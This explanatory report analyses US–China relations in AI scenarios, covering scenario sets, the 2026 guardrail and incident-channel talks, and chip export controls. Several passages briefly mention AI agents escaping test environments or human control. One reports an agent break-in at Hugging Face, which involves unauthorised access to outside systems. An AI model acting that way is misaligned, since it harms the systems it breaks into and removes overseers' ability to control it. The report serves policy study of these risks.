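# Managed rivalry, sabotage deterrence, decoupling and war: great-power relations in AI scenarios

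## What lies between an open AI race and cooperation?

A scenario describes a course of future events against which people test their plans, and is not in itself a forecast. Scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) often follow the technology towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, or towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They also need to describe how the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, deal with each other. The simplest scenarios offer either an open race, in which the rivals build AI as fast as they can with no agreed limits, or cooperation, in which they set limits together and share some of the work or the benefits. Real rivals can also compete while taking care to avoid conflict, pull their economies apart, sabotage each other in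 secret, hold each other back by threatening sabotage, or go to war.

### Why US–China relations are a main uncertainty

A government that fears falling behind a rival in AI has reason to spend more, share less and cut testing short, and a rival that sees this has reason to do the same. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Perry World House judged that the race between the leading AI powers would likely intensify as part of the wider contest between the United States and China.

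How hard each side races depends on what it thinks the winner gets. The largest prize would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let one power impose its will on all others. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sullivan, a former US National Security Adviser, and Feldman, who formerly built government AI systems, treat a self-reinforcing lead that nobody can catch as a limiting case, not as their starting assumption. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is more doubtful. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would first have to put it to specific valuable uses at a lower cost than the alternatives, and some of those attempts could fail. If CNAS is right, falling a few months behind is only a setback and leaders can risk some restraint, but if a lead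 does reinforce itself, each side would see it as reckless to show restraint first.

Nobody can settle that dispute in advance, so scenario writers explore several answers. Some follow a single storyline in detail, as Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues did in *AI 2027* (2025). Others vary a few factors, or axes, to produce a set of futures. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight for RAND, a US policy research organisation, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, and tested them in 26 interviews. They chose futures for the size of their impact, not their likelihood, and state that the eight are "not meant to be predictions". Their reason is the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

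A reader should not assume that eight futures in a set of scenarios are equally likely. The set helps a planner see which assumption a policy rests on, and then choose signposts, which are observable signs that one future is becoming more likely than another.

### Why chips, and therefore Taiwan, matter

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. It is probably the ingredient of AI that governments can most easily count and block, because chips are physical goods made in a small number of factories. A trained model, by contrast, is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who holds it can copy and send. Sullivan and Feldman call compute the foundation of AI capability because whoever controls the chips, the data centres and the energy to run them determines who can train and deploy the leading systems.

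Export controls, legal limits on selling goods or services to a foreign buyer, have become Washington's main tool against Chinese AI. They have two weaknesses. No country controls the whole chip supply chain, so the United States needs allies such as Japan and South Korea to refuse the same sales, as Pavel and colleagues point out. Companies can also use chips without owning them by renting processing power from data centres in third countries, a route that BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, set out to close in November 2026.

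Taiwan dominates the chip industry because one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, leads in producing the most advanced chips. Beijing has claimed Taiwan as its own territory since long before AI chips mattered. A war over that claim would disrupt AI development far from the island, and AI gives both the United States and China a further reason to care who controls it. Pavel and colleagues call Taiwan's factories a potential flashpoint for this reason. They also warn that control over the key points in the supply chain may not be enough to stop a rival. Sullivan and Feldman add that chip controls become close to useless if China builds a full set of its own chips and tools.

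### Seven states, three tests

In what follows, a state is a lasting pattern of dealings between rival powers, and "country" or "government" serves for the political body.

Managed rivalry is competition that both sides act to keep from escalating. They may do so without a written agreement, for instance by leaving certain targets alone. Détente with guardrails adds to this a few explicit limits or communication channels, such as a ban on one military use of AI or a hotline for accidents. Decoupling separates two countries' technology supply, markets and research. If other countries then tie themselves to one power's chips, models and rules, they form a bloc.

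The gray zone covers hostile acts that a government keeps below the level that would provoke open war, such as hacking, stealing designs or covertly damaging a data centre. Under mutual sabotage deterrence, each side refrains from trying to dominate because the other could wreck its AI projects. The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in 2025. War is open armed conflict, including preventive war, which one side starts because it expects the enemy to be stronger later.

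Three questions distinguish these states: whether the rivals have agreed on any limits, whether the supply chain has split, and whether either side is using force or sabotage. A dash in the table means the state is compatible with either answer.

| State | Agreed limits? | Split supply chain? | Force or sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | No | – | – |
| Managed rivalry | Tacit restraint at least | – | Not openly |
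| Détente with guardrails | Yes, a few explicit ones | – | Not openly |
| Decoupling | – | Yes | – |
| Gray zone | – | – | Yes, below open war |
| Mutual sabotage deterrence | – | – | As a threat |
| War | – | Almost certainly | Yes, openly |

The lines between some of these scenarios are blurry. Decoupling can be partial, since two countries can stop trading advanced chips and still trade nearly everything else. Spying is hard to classify under the third test, because stealing a model leaves the victim's machines running but the victim may still treat the theft as a hostile act. A threat of sabotage may need an occasional small demonstration to stay believable, which can make deterrence hard to distinguish from the gray zone.

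Most rows in the table fix the answer to one test and leave the others open (marked with dashes), so two situations can exist at the same time unless they require opposite answers to the same test. For example, détente with guardrails can coexist with decoupling but not with an open race.

In one week of November 2026, the United States engaged in bloc-building, tightened export controls aimed at China and discussed AI guardrails with Beijing. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that on Sunday 15 November the State Department announced a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, signed by the United States and nine partners, among them Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates. The next day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule on remote access. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips for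 data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. On 20 November Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be.

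On the first test, the answer at the end of November 2026 was "barely". The one concrete limit was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On the second test, the split was widening but incomplete, since Trump was still willing to sell China "older chips". On the third, Beijing responded to the chip rule by threatening countermeasures, not force, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The best short description is managed rivalry with partial decoupling and the first outline of guardrails.

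Since 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The "super intelligence chips" in the BIS announcement are ordinary AI chips, and the phrase does not refer to machines that outperform people.

Like the Trump administration, CNAS mixes rivalry with cooperation. It describes rivalry and the need for coordination as in "constant tension", and advises US policymakers to manage that tension rather than choose unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation. Its recommendations cover most of the table and include diplomatic channels with China on AGI, a guarantee that US technology does not aid Chinese AI, preparations to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI.

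### Where the published scenario sets put these states

The three best-developed scenario sets vary the technology or who controls it, and treat relations between the two governments as a result rather than as an axis.

RAND's newsletter item *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (July 2025) introduced the eight futures of Pavel and colleagues, which combine two levels of centralisation with four geopolitical outcomes. In each future, either several actors race closely or one actor leads. The four outcomes are that AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts.

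"Cold War 2" is the closest to an open race. The United States and China try to deny each other chips and research, reach roughly equal AGI anyway, and have little room to coordinate on safety while their forces face each other around Taiwan. In "The New '90s", the US government takes direct control of AI development, and its rivals trail by more than a year, perhaps because export controls work. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", the United States and its allies share a market and shut adversaries out. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI accident frightens governments into a treaty with international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China both sign it but keep funding AGI beyond its limits. "Mushroom Cloud Computing" is the war scenario, in which China sees the US lead as a threat to its survival and considers drastic action, including against Taiwan. The other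 three scenarios involve Chinese dominance, AGI in the hands of many non-state groups, and AGI systems that escape human control.

None of the eight scenarios describes a limited agreement that holds because both sides keep it, or a peace kept by the threat of sabotage, although a footnote cites the MAIM paper. The choice of interviewees may partly explain this. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they spoke mainly with AI experts, whose focus on the technology may have shaped the scenarios.

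The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios in the same month. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) developed them by combining expert consultation with a systematic listing of factors. The scenarios vary mainly along two axes, according to the Centre's *The future of AI*: the speed of progress, which is fast or gradual, and control, which lies with one dominant actor or several competing ones. Each scenario branches once into two possible outcomes, making ten endings in all.

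The scenario "Plateau" is a good test of how much technology alone determines relations between the great powers. AI progress stalls, analysts stop believing that AI will give a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race fades even though the trade war goes on. The stall lasts in one ending, but in the other a late breakthrough spreads through freely downloadable models. Hackers use these models widely, and governments often ignore attacks on their rivals, which is gray-zone conduct by omission. Later the United States, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing the largest models. This ending includes no US–China bargain, no war and no deterrence by sabotage.

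Sullivan and Feldman sort AI futures into eight worlds, according to whether AI advances to superintelligence or stays "bounded and jagged" (strong in some fields and weak in others), whether catching up with a breakthrough is easy or hard, and whether China races for the frontier or concentrates on adopting and copying. They advise testing each policy in all eight. For example, in World One, where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten export controls to the limit of what Washington can enforce. In World Seven, where AI is bounded, copying is easy and China is racing, controls bring less benefit and in extreme cases might hurt the American effort to spread its own systems abroad.

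The third axis comes closest to covering US-China relations, but it describes China's investment strategy, not what the two governments do to each other. No world includes a war, and none depends on mutual sabotage. World One comes closest, because a United States that reached superintelligence first would have to decide "whether to take steps to prevent others from reaching the same capability". The essay does not describe those steps or how Beijing might act if it expected them.

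Leaving relations off the axes is a drawback because relations also shape the factors that are on them. Pavel and colleagues concede that their axes are not independent, because export controls help determine how many countries have enough compute to build AGI. Sullivan and Feldman likewise expect Beijing's decision on whether to race to depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing, and Washington's decisions partly determine how hard it is to catch up.

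Both American sets of scenarios include agreed limits, but these look weak. Verification of the Corked Bottle treaty is patchy. Sullivan and Feldman think a US–Chinese restraint agreement in World One would be fragile, because the two countries distrust each other and could gain from breaking it. They are a little more hopeful about World Three, where superintelligence is possible and anyone can copy it quickly. A deal there would be no easier to enforce, but both governments would have to fear terrorists and rogue states as well as each other.

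## What can limited guardrail agreements between rivals achieve?

The limits that Washington and Beijing have discussed since 2024 mostly concern warning each other about accidents, comparing safety tests and keeping people in charge of weapons. They are much more modest than a pact to hold back from building superintelligence, and a government has less to gain by breaking them.

### Why distrustful rivals agree on narrow limits

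Whether a limit lasts depends on how much a government would gain by breaking it and how likely the other side is to notice. Where the gain is close to zero, the limit can last without inspection. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a software fault to launch a nuclear missile, so each has reason to keep a person in charge of the launch even if it suspects the other does not. As the gain from cheating rises, distrustful governments need better ways to detect violations.

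Some dangers also threaten both countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, has said they could cover autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In China, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

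*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more self-interested reason for safety talks. Former US officials said the talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This motive requires no trust, but it gives each side a reason to be careful about what it tells the other.

People who design guardrail talks try to leave out the issues the rivals are in dispute over. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a University of Oxford study, looks for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents, and excludes topics that are too sensitive or tied to existing disputes. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel that gives neither side an advantage and leaves hostile acts by states to be handled elsewhere.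 This approach makes agreement easier to reach, but it doesn't address the contest over chips and leading models.

### Which limits can a rival check?

A hotline is the easiest guardrail to check, because each side finds out at once whether the other answers. But a working line does not oblige either side to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

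Incident notices are harder to check. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a hospital network in the other, the victim will probably notice and can ask why it got no warning. An accident that stays inside a laboratory has no victim abroad to notice it, so a government could keep quiet about it at little risk.

If rivals share testing methods, each can try the other's tests on its own models and judge whether they work. But neither can confirm that the other ran the tests on an unreleased model or acted on a bad result.

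Caps on training would limit how much compute a developer may use to build a model. Large data centres are visible from the air and draw a lot of power, so a rival could roughly estimate a country's total capacity. But it would need inspectors or monitoring equipment on site to tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers.

A rule requiring human control of weapons is probably the hardest limit to check. Someone watching a drone strike cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose the target, and a military could change the software the day after an inspection.

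By this ordering, caps on training should come before human control, yet the two governments have endorsed some form of human control and have not agreed on any cap. The reason is that each would gain more by cheating on a cap. A cap would restrict what both countries are racing to build, whereas a machine that can start a nuclear war on its own is of little use to either. In ordinary combat, there is more to gain by cheating on human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide and act faster than their enemies. Waiting for a human decision slows an army down, which gives it a motive to cheat.

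### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. The two sides identified critical areas of risk but produced no significant results, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*.

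In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Negotiating this simple statement took more than a year. One obstacle, in Asialink's account, was that talks with Washington on AI and nuclear security would open a gap between China and Russia. The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed.

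Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that four months later neither government had signed anything on guardrails. Officials met in the United States in September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described the meeting beforehand as the first official talks solely on AI since Trump's return to office, while China's commerce ministry described it as a first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

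The United States and China each published an account of what they had agreed at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, on 25 and 26 September 2026. Both accounts included a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, and Trump announced his "joint guardrails".

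| Subject | US account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next meeting by November | AI dialogue on risks and benefits, next round in November | Each side's written account, September 2026 |
| Incident channel | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for AI-related incidents | Each side's written account, September 2026 |
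| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects" the US wording | Accounts differ |
| Military AI | Humans always involved, at least in major operations | AI must stay under human control | US version spoken only, November 2026 |
| "Joint guardrails" | The two presidents will draw some up | Closer communication and coordination on AI risks | US announcement without details, November 2026 |

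The September accounts match closely on substance. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes the White House wording, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives nearly the same commitments for the Chinese side. The two sides differ on the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that Beijing said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it. This seemingly minor dispute could cause trouble, because an official who read the American term literally might think that an accident with an ordinary system falls outside the channel.

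Accounts of the Shenzhen talks differ more widely. According to AsiaOne, Bessent described the military understanding in a single interview as covering "any military decisions that SI makes", then "major military actions", then the launch of any "major military operation". The widest version would require a person to take part in choosing each target, while the narrowest might require only that a general approve the campaign. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, also raised the question of scope and noted that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted Bessent alongside the Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". VOA found that none of the written statements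 after the talks included the military understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

The Lima statement of 2024 therefore remains the firmer commitment, although it covers only nuclear weapons. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, but AsiaOne and KJZZ describe no formal session there, so it is unclear whether the November round took place. As of early December 2026, the two presidents' next chance to meet was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

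Beijing also wants a wider framework than Washington does. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry welcomed the bilateral dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. VOA quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". For now, two-way talks are the format both governments accept.

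### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most practical item in the September accounts, but it is still mostly a plan. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

A government can pass on only what it knows, and private companies build the leading American models. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In early December 2026, the White House announced pledges by six American companies, including OpenAI and Google. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by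 the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quoted the White House statement, the companies promised an external auditor by the end of December, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and a timetable for technical controls that would stop models from entering outside systems in unexpected ways. The technical controls might help a company notice a runaway agent sooner, but none of the pledges Sputnik listed requires it to tell the government.

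The two governments also have to agree on a threshold for sending a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which is a low bar. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 would have met it, even though the victim was also an American company, and Washington might not want to report such an incident to Beijing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another US think tank, expects a higher bar of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Before the September summit, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposal that concerned incidents threatening national security. A high threshold spares both sides embarrassment, but the channel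 would then go unused for long periods, and nobody would know whether it worked. Logogram proposes regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep it in use.

Even with a clear threshold, governments would still have to tell accidents from attacks. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and Logogram would send attacks by states to other channels. In the first hours of a cyberattack, however, the victim often cannot tell whether a runaway agent or a hostile military is behind it. A government that had launched the attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, a government reporting an accident has to supply evidence, such as records of what the agent did and when its developer lost control of it.

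The channel therefore needs technical staff who can read such records quickly. Triolo suggests that they could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Sisson thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries, so the staff would also need a way to alert them.

Evidence that convinces a rival may also give away secrets. Records that prove where an agent came from could reveal what the model can do or which security weakness it exploited. Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The former officials Chow cited value the talks for what they reveal about China's weaknesses, and Chinese officials could value them for what they reveal about American ones. The likely compromise is a short notice with just enough detail to show that an incident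 was not an attack. Engineers from both sides would have to agree on what it includes before an emergency.

### The Cold War precedent

Détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s, produced both caps on weapons and rules of conduct. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led in May 1972 to a treaty on missile defences and a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the counting. The freeze did not limit warheads, so both countries kept fitting several to each missile, and their arsenals grew. Carter and Brezhnev signed a second treaty in 1979, but Soviet troops then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never ratified it.

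A cap on training compute could have the same result. Developers who had reached the limit would have a strong incentive to look for better algorithms, or to use more compute for running models than for training them. Inspectors would also have a harder job than in the 1970s, because a model, unlike a missile silo, can be moved in seconds by anyone who has a copy.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after years in which their ships and aircraft had harassed each other and sometimes collided. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and banned them from staging mock attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. It did not limit the size of either navy. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. The agreement stayed in effect through the early 1980s, when détente had ended and relations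 were hostile.

The September 2026 channel resembles this agreement more than it does SALT, because it limits nobody's capabilities. But its foundations are weaker, because the two governments have published no rules of conduct to go with it, and American officials would be speaking for private companies, whereas the naval officers could give orders to the ships they were discussing.

The United States and China have a naval forum under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take it as a model for a standing dialogue on AI incidents. They argue from precedent that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see a practical or strategic benefit. But Beijing called off the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker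 of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Trade disputes may also disrupt the AI dialogue if China's commerce ministry keeps treating it as part of the trade consultations.

The same dependence on the wider relationship matters for the coexistence scenario in *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s*, published in October 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. In that scenario, the two rivals still compete in the 2030s but have steadier relations. The events of 2026 fit it only in part. The AI channel is one of several stabilising measures, along with the Board of Trade and work on military crisis communications. But the trade truce that protects these measures was due to expire on 10 November, and Mint reported an extension of only two months.

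### Do guardrails build trust or only talk?

Those who think guardrails build trust point out that small agreements have made larger ones possible. Asialink wrote that the Lima statement mattered because it showed the two countries could manage a risk together while competing hard. Two years later, their leaders were discussing human control over military operations in general. Analysts told CBS News that the September summit was valuable for its working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement in November could provide a foundation for later cooperation.

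Sceptics can point to how little past talks have produced. The Geneva channel disappeared within a year, the May 2026 summit led to no signed guardrails, and, according to KJZZ, the Shenzhen trip produced mainly agreements to keep talking. Washington's tighter rule on renting chips took effect on the day the two presidents met. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what relations allow, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

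The sceptics are probably right that guardrails will not restrain the race, since none of these measures requires either country to give up anything it wants for competitive reasons. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne. Guardrails could still have a smaller benefit, by making a runaway agent or a false alarm less likely to turn into a confrontation. It is too early to tell whether they do this, because there is no public evidence that either government has used the channel. Even McGuire accepts that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

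### What détente means for the pace and safety of AI

By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to nothing that would slow AI development, and détente of this kind leaves both countries free to build as fast as they can. The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said in November that US laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

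Some American AI leaders would like to slow down but believe China limits how far they can. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over China allows, and so should make that lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be sufficient, nobody gave a clear answer. Evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet many Americans still describe China as catching up or even winning. If she is right, a wider lead will not bring restraint. Talks might help by giving Washington a more accurate picture of Chinese AI, but her evidence suggests that people afraid of losing can discount reassuring information.

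The gains for safety are more plausible, and they do not depend on either side slowing down. If a Chinese company reported how an agent had escaped from its test environment, an American company with a similar set-up could close the same gap, and vice versa. Shared testing methods could help weaker developers find dangerous abilities before release. But leaders might treat a hotline as a reason to accept more dangerous systems. To affect the pace of development directly, an agreement would have to cover the training or release of models, and the two governments would then need a way to check each other's data centres.

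## How do export controls and sanctions split AI development?

The guardrail talks did not cover who gets advanced chips, the issue on which Washington and Beijing disagree most. Governments use export controls to slow a rival by withholding something it cannot yet make. If the controls last, the rival has a strong reason to learn to make it, and the two countries may end up building AI on different hardware, with different software and for different customers.

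### From a withheld chip to a separate industry

Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell China chips above a set level of processing performance. The rules also apply to foreign companies whose products depend on American technology, as almost all advanced chips do. Sanctions target buyers instead of products. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to any company or university on the department's blacklist, the Entity List.

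Chinese developers have less compute than they want and pay more for it. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, roughly three times its price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Chinese chips still cannot match the H200, an older chip from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. The shortage has also slowed development. Several Chinese laboratories now take a year or more between models instead of six months, according to an ABC News report relayed in *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investors' site.

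High chip prices attract smugglers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Researchers have also found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that the US government bars from China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The patterns are indirect evidence, but they fit earlier claims by US officials about DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two leading Chinese laboratories.

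Other Chinese developers rented chips abroad, which was legal until the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that such rentals supplied 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Companies cannot plan around a supply of smuggled or rented chips.

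A Chinese company that cannot get enough Nvidia chips has reason to buy from Huawei, the telecoms company that leads China's chip effort, even when Huawei's chips are slower. The buyer's payments help fund Huawei's next design. Beijing adds to the demand by rationing imports. In July 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training. Beijing wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference, the work of running a finished model. Demand is so strong that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60%, citing a shortage of components, according to Inc. Russia.

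Software makes the separation hard to undo. Most AI developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and code tuned for it needs reworking before it runs well on a Huawei chip. Huawei also connects its chips with its own networking protocol, which it says will soon link as many as 100,000 of them (The Straits Times, *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*). A laboratory that has rebuilt its tools around this system is likely to design its next model to suit it, and returning to Nvidia would mean rebuilding them again. Foreign customers who buy the system also adopt its software and technical standards, so a national industry can become the core of an international bloc.

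By late 2026 China was partway through this process. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but the leading Chinese laboratories still rely mainly on Nvidia chips for training. Running models is easier to move to weaker chips because a company can divide users' requests among many small groups of them, whereas training a large model requires thousands of chips to work closely together.

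### How Washington moved the ceiling

The Biden administration imposed the first broad export controls in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes them partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send China advanced chips and the machines that make them |
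| October 2023 | Changed the performance thresholds, which caught chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule |
| December 2024 | Controlled more chip-making tools and added many Chinese companies to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but decided in May not to enforce it |
| April 2025 | Blocked Nvidia's H20 chip, then let sales resume from July |
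| December 2025 and January 2026 | Opened H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers |
| November 2026 | Extended licensing to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and formally withdrew the Diffusion Framework |

Nvidia responded to the early rules by designing chips for China that were weak enough to stay under the limit. One of these, the H20, was useful mainly for inference. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, explains that Washington came to see inference as the last choke point on hardware, because AI agents depend on it. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip.

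Allowing H200 sales was a larger concession, because the chip can train advanced models as well as run them. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers" and that the United States would receive 25% (Pearl, *Nvidia Stops Shipping H200s to Customers in China*, 2026). Under the January rule, Washington would review licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

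Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter told US lawmakers that the company had asked the Chinese buyers Alibaba and ByteDance for feedback on a draft of these conditions, and that he had passed their feedback on to US agencies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of it.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the department approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). The records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips arrived (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

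Beijing was then the main obstacle to delivery. By early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large imports, CNA reported. Several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

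Three days later, Bessent attributed the weak trade to "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they tried to build their own chips, AsiaOne reported. The push for domestic chips is a more convincing explanation than a lack of orders, because Chinese companies clearly want American chips. Besides paying triple for H200 servers, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. But they lacked Beijing's permission to import H200s in bulk.

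Beijing is giving up a lot of compute. The Institute for Progress expected China's total to reach the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2026, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen*. The H200s in Hong Kong would add about a third to that total, unless the estimate already includes them, since an H200 has about the same processing rate as an H100.

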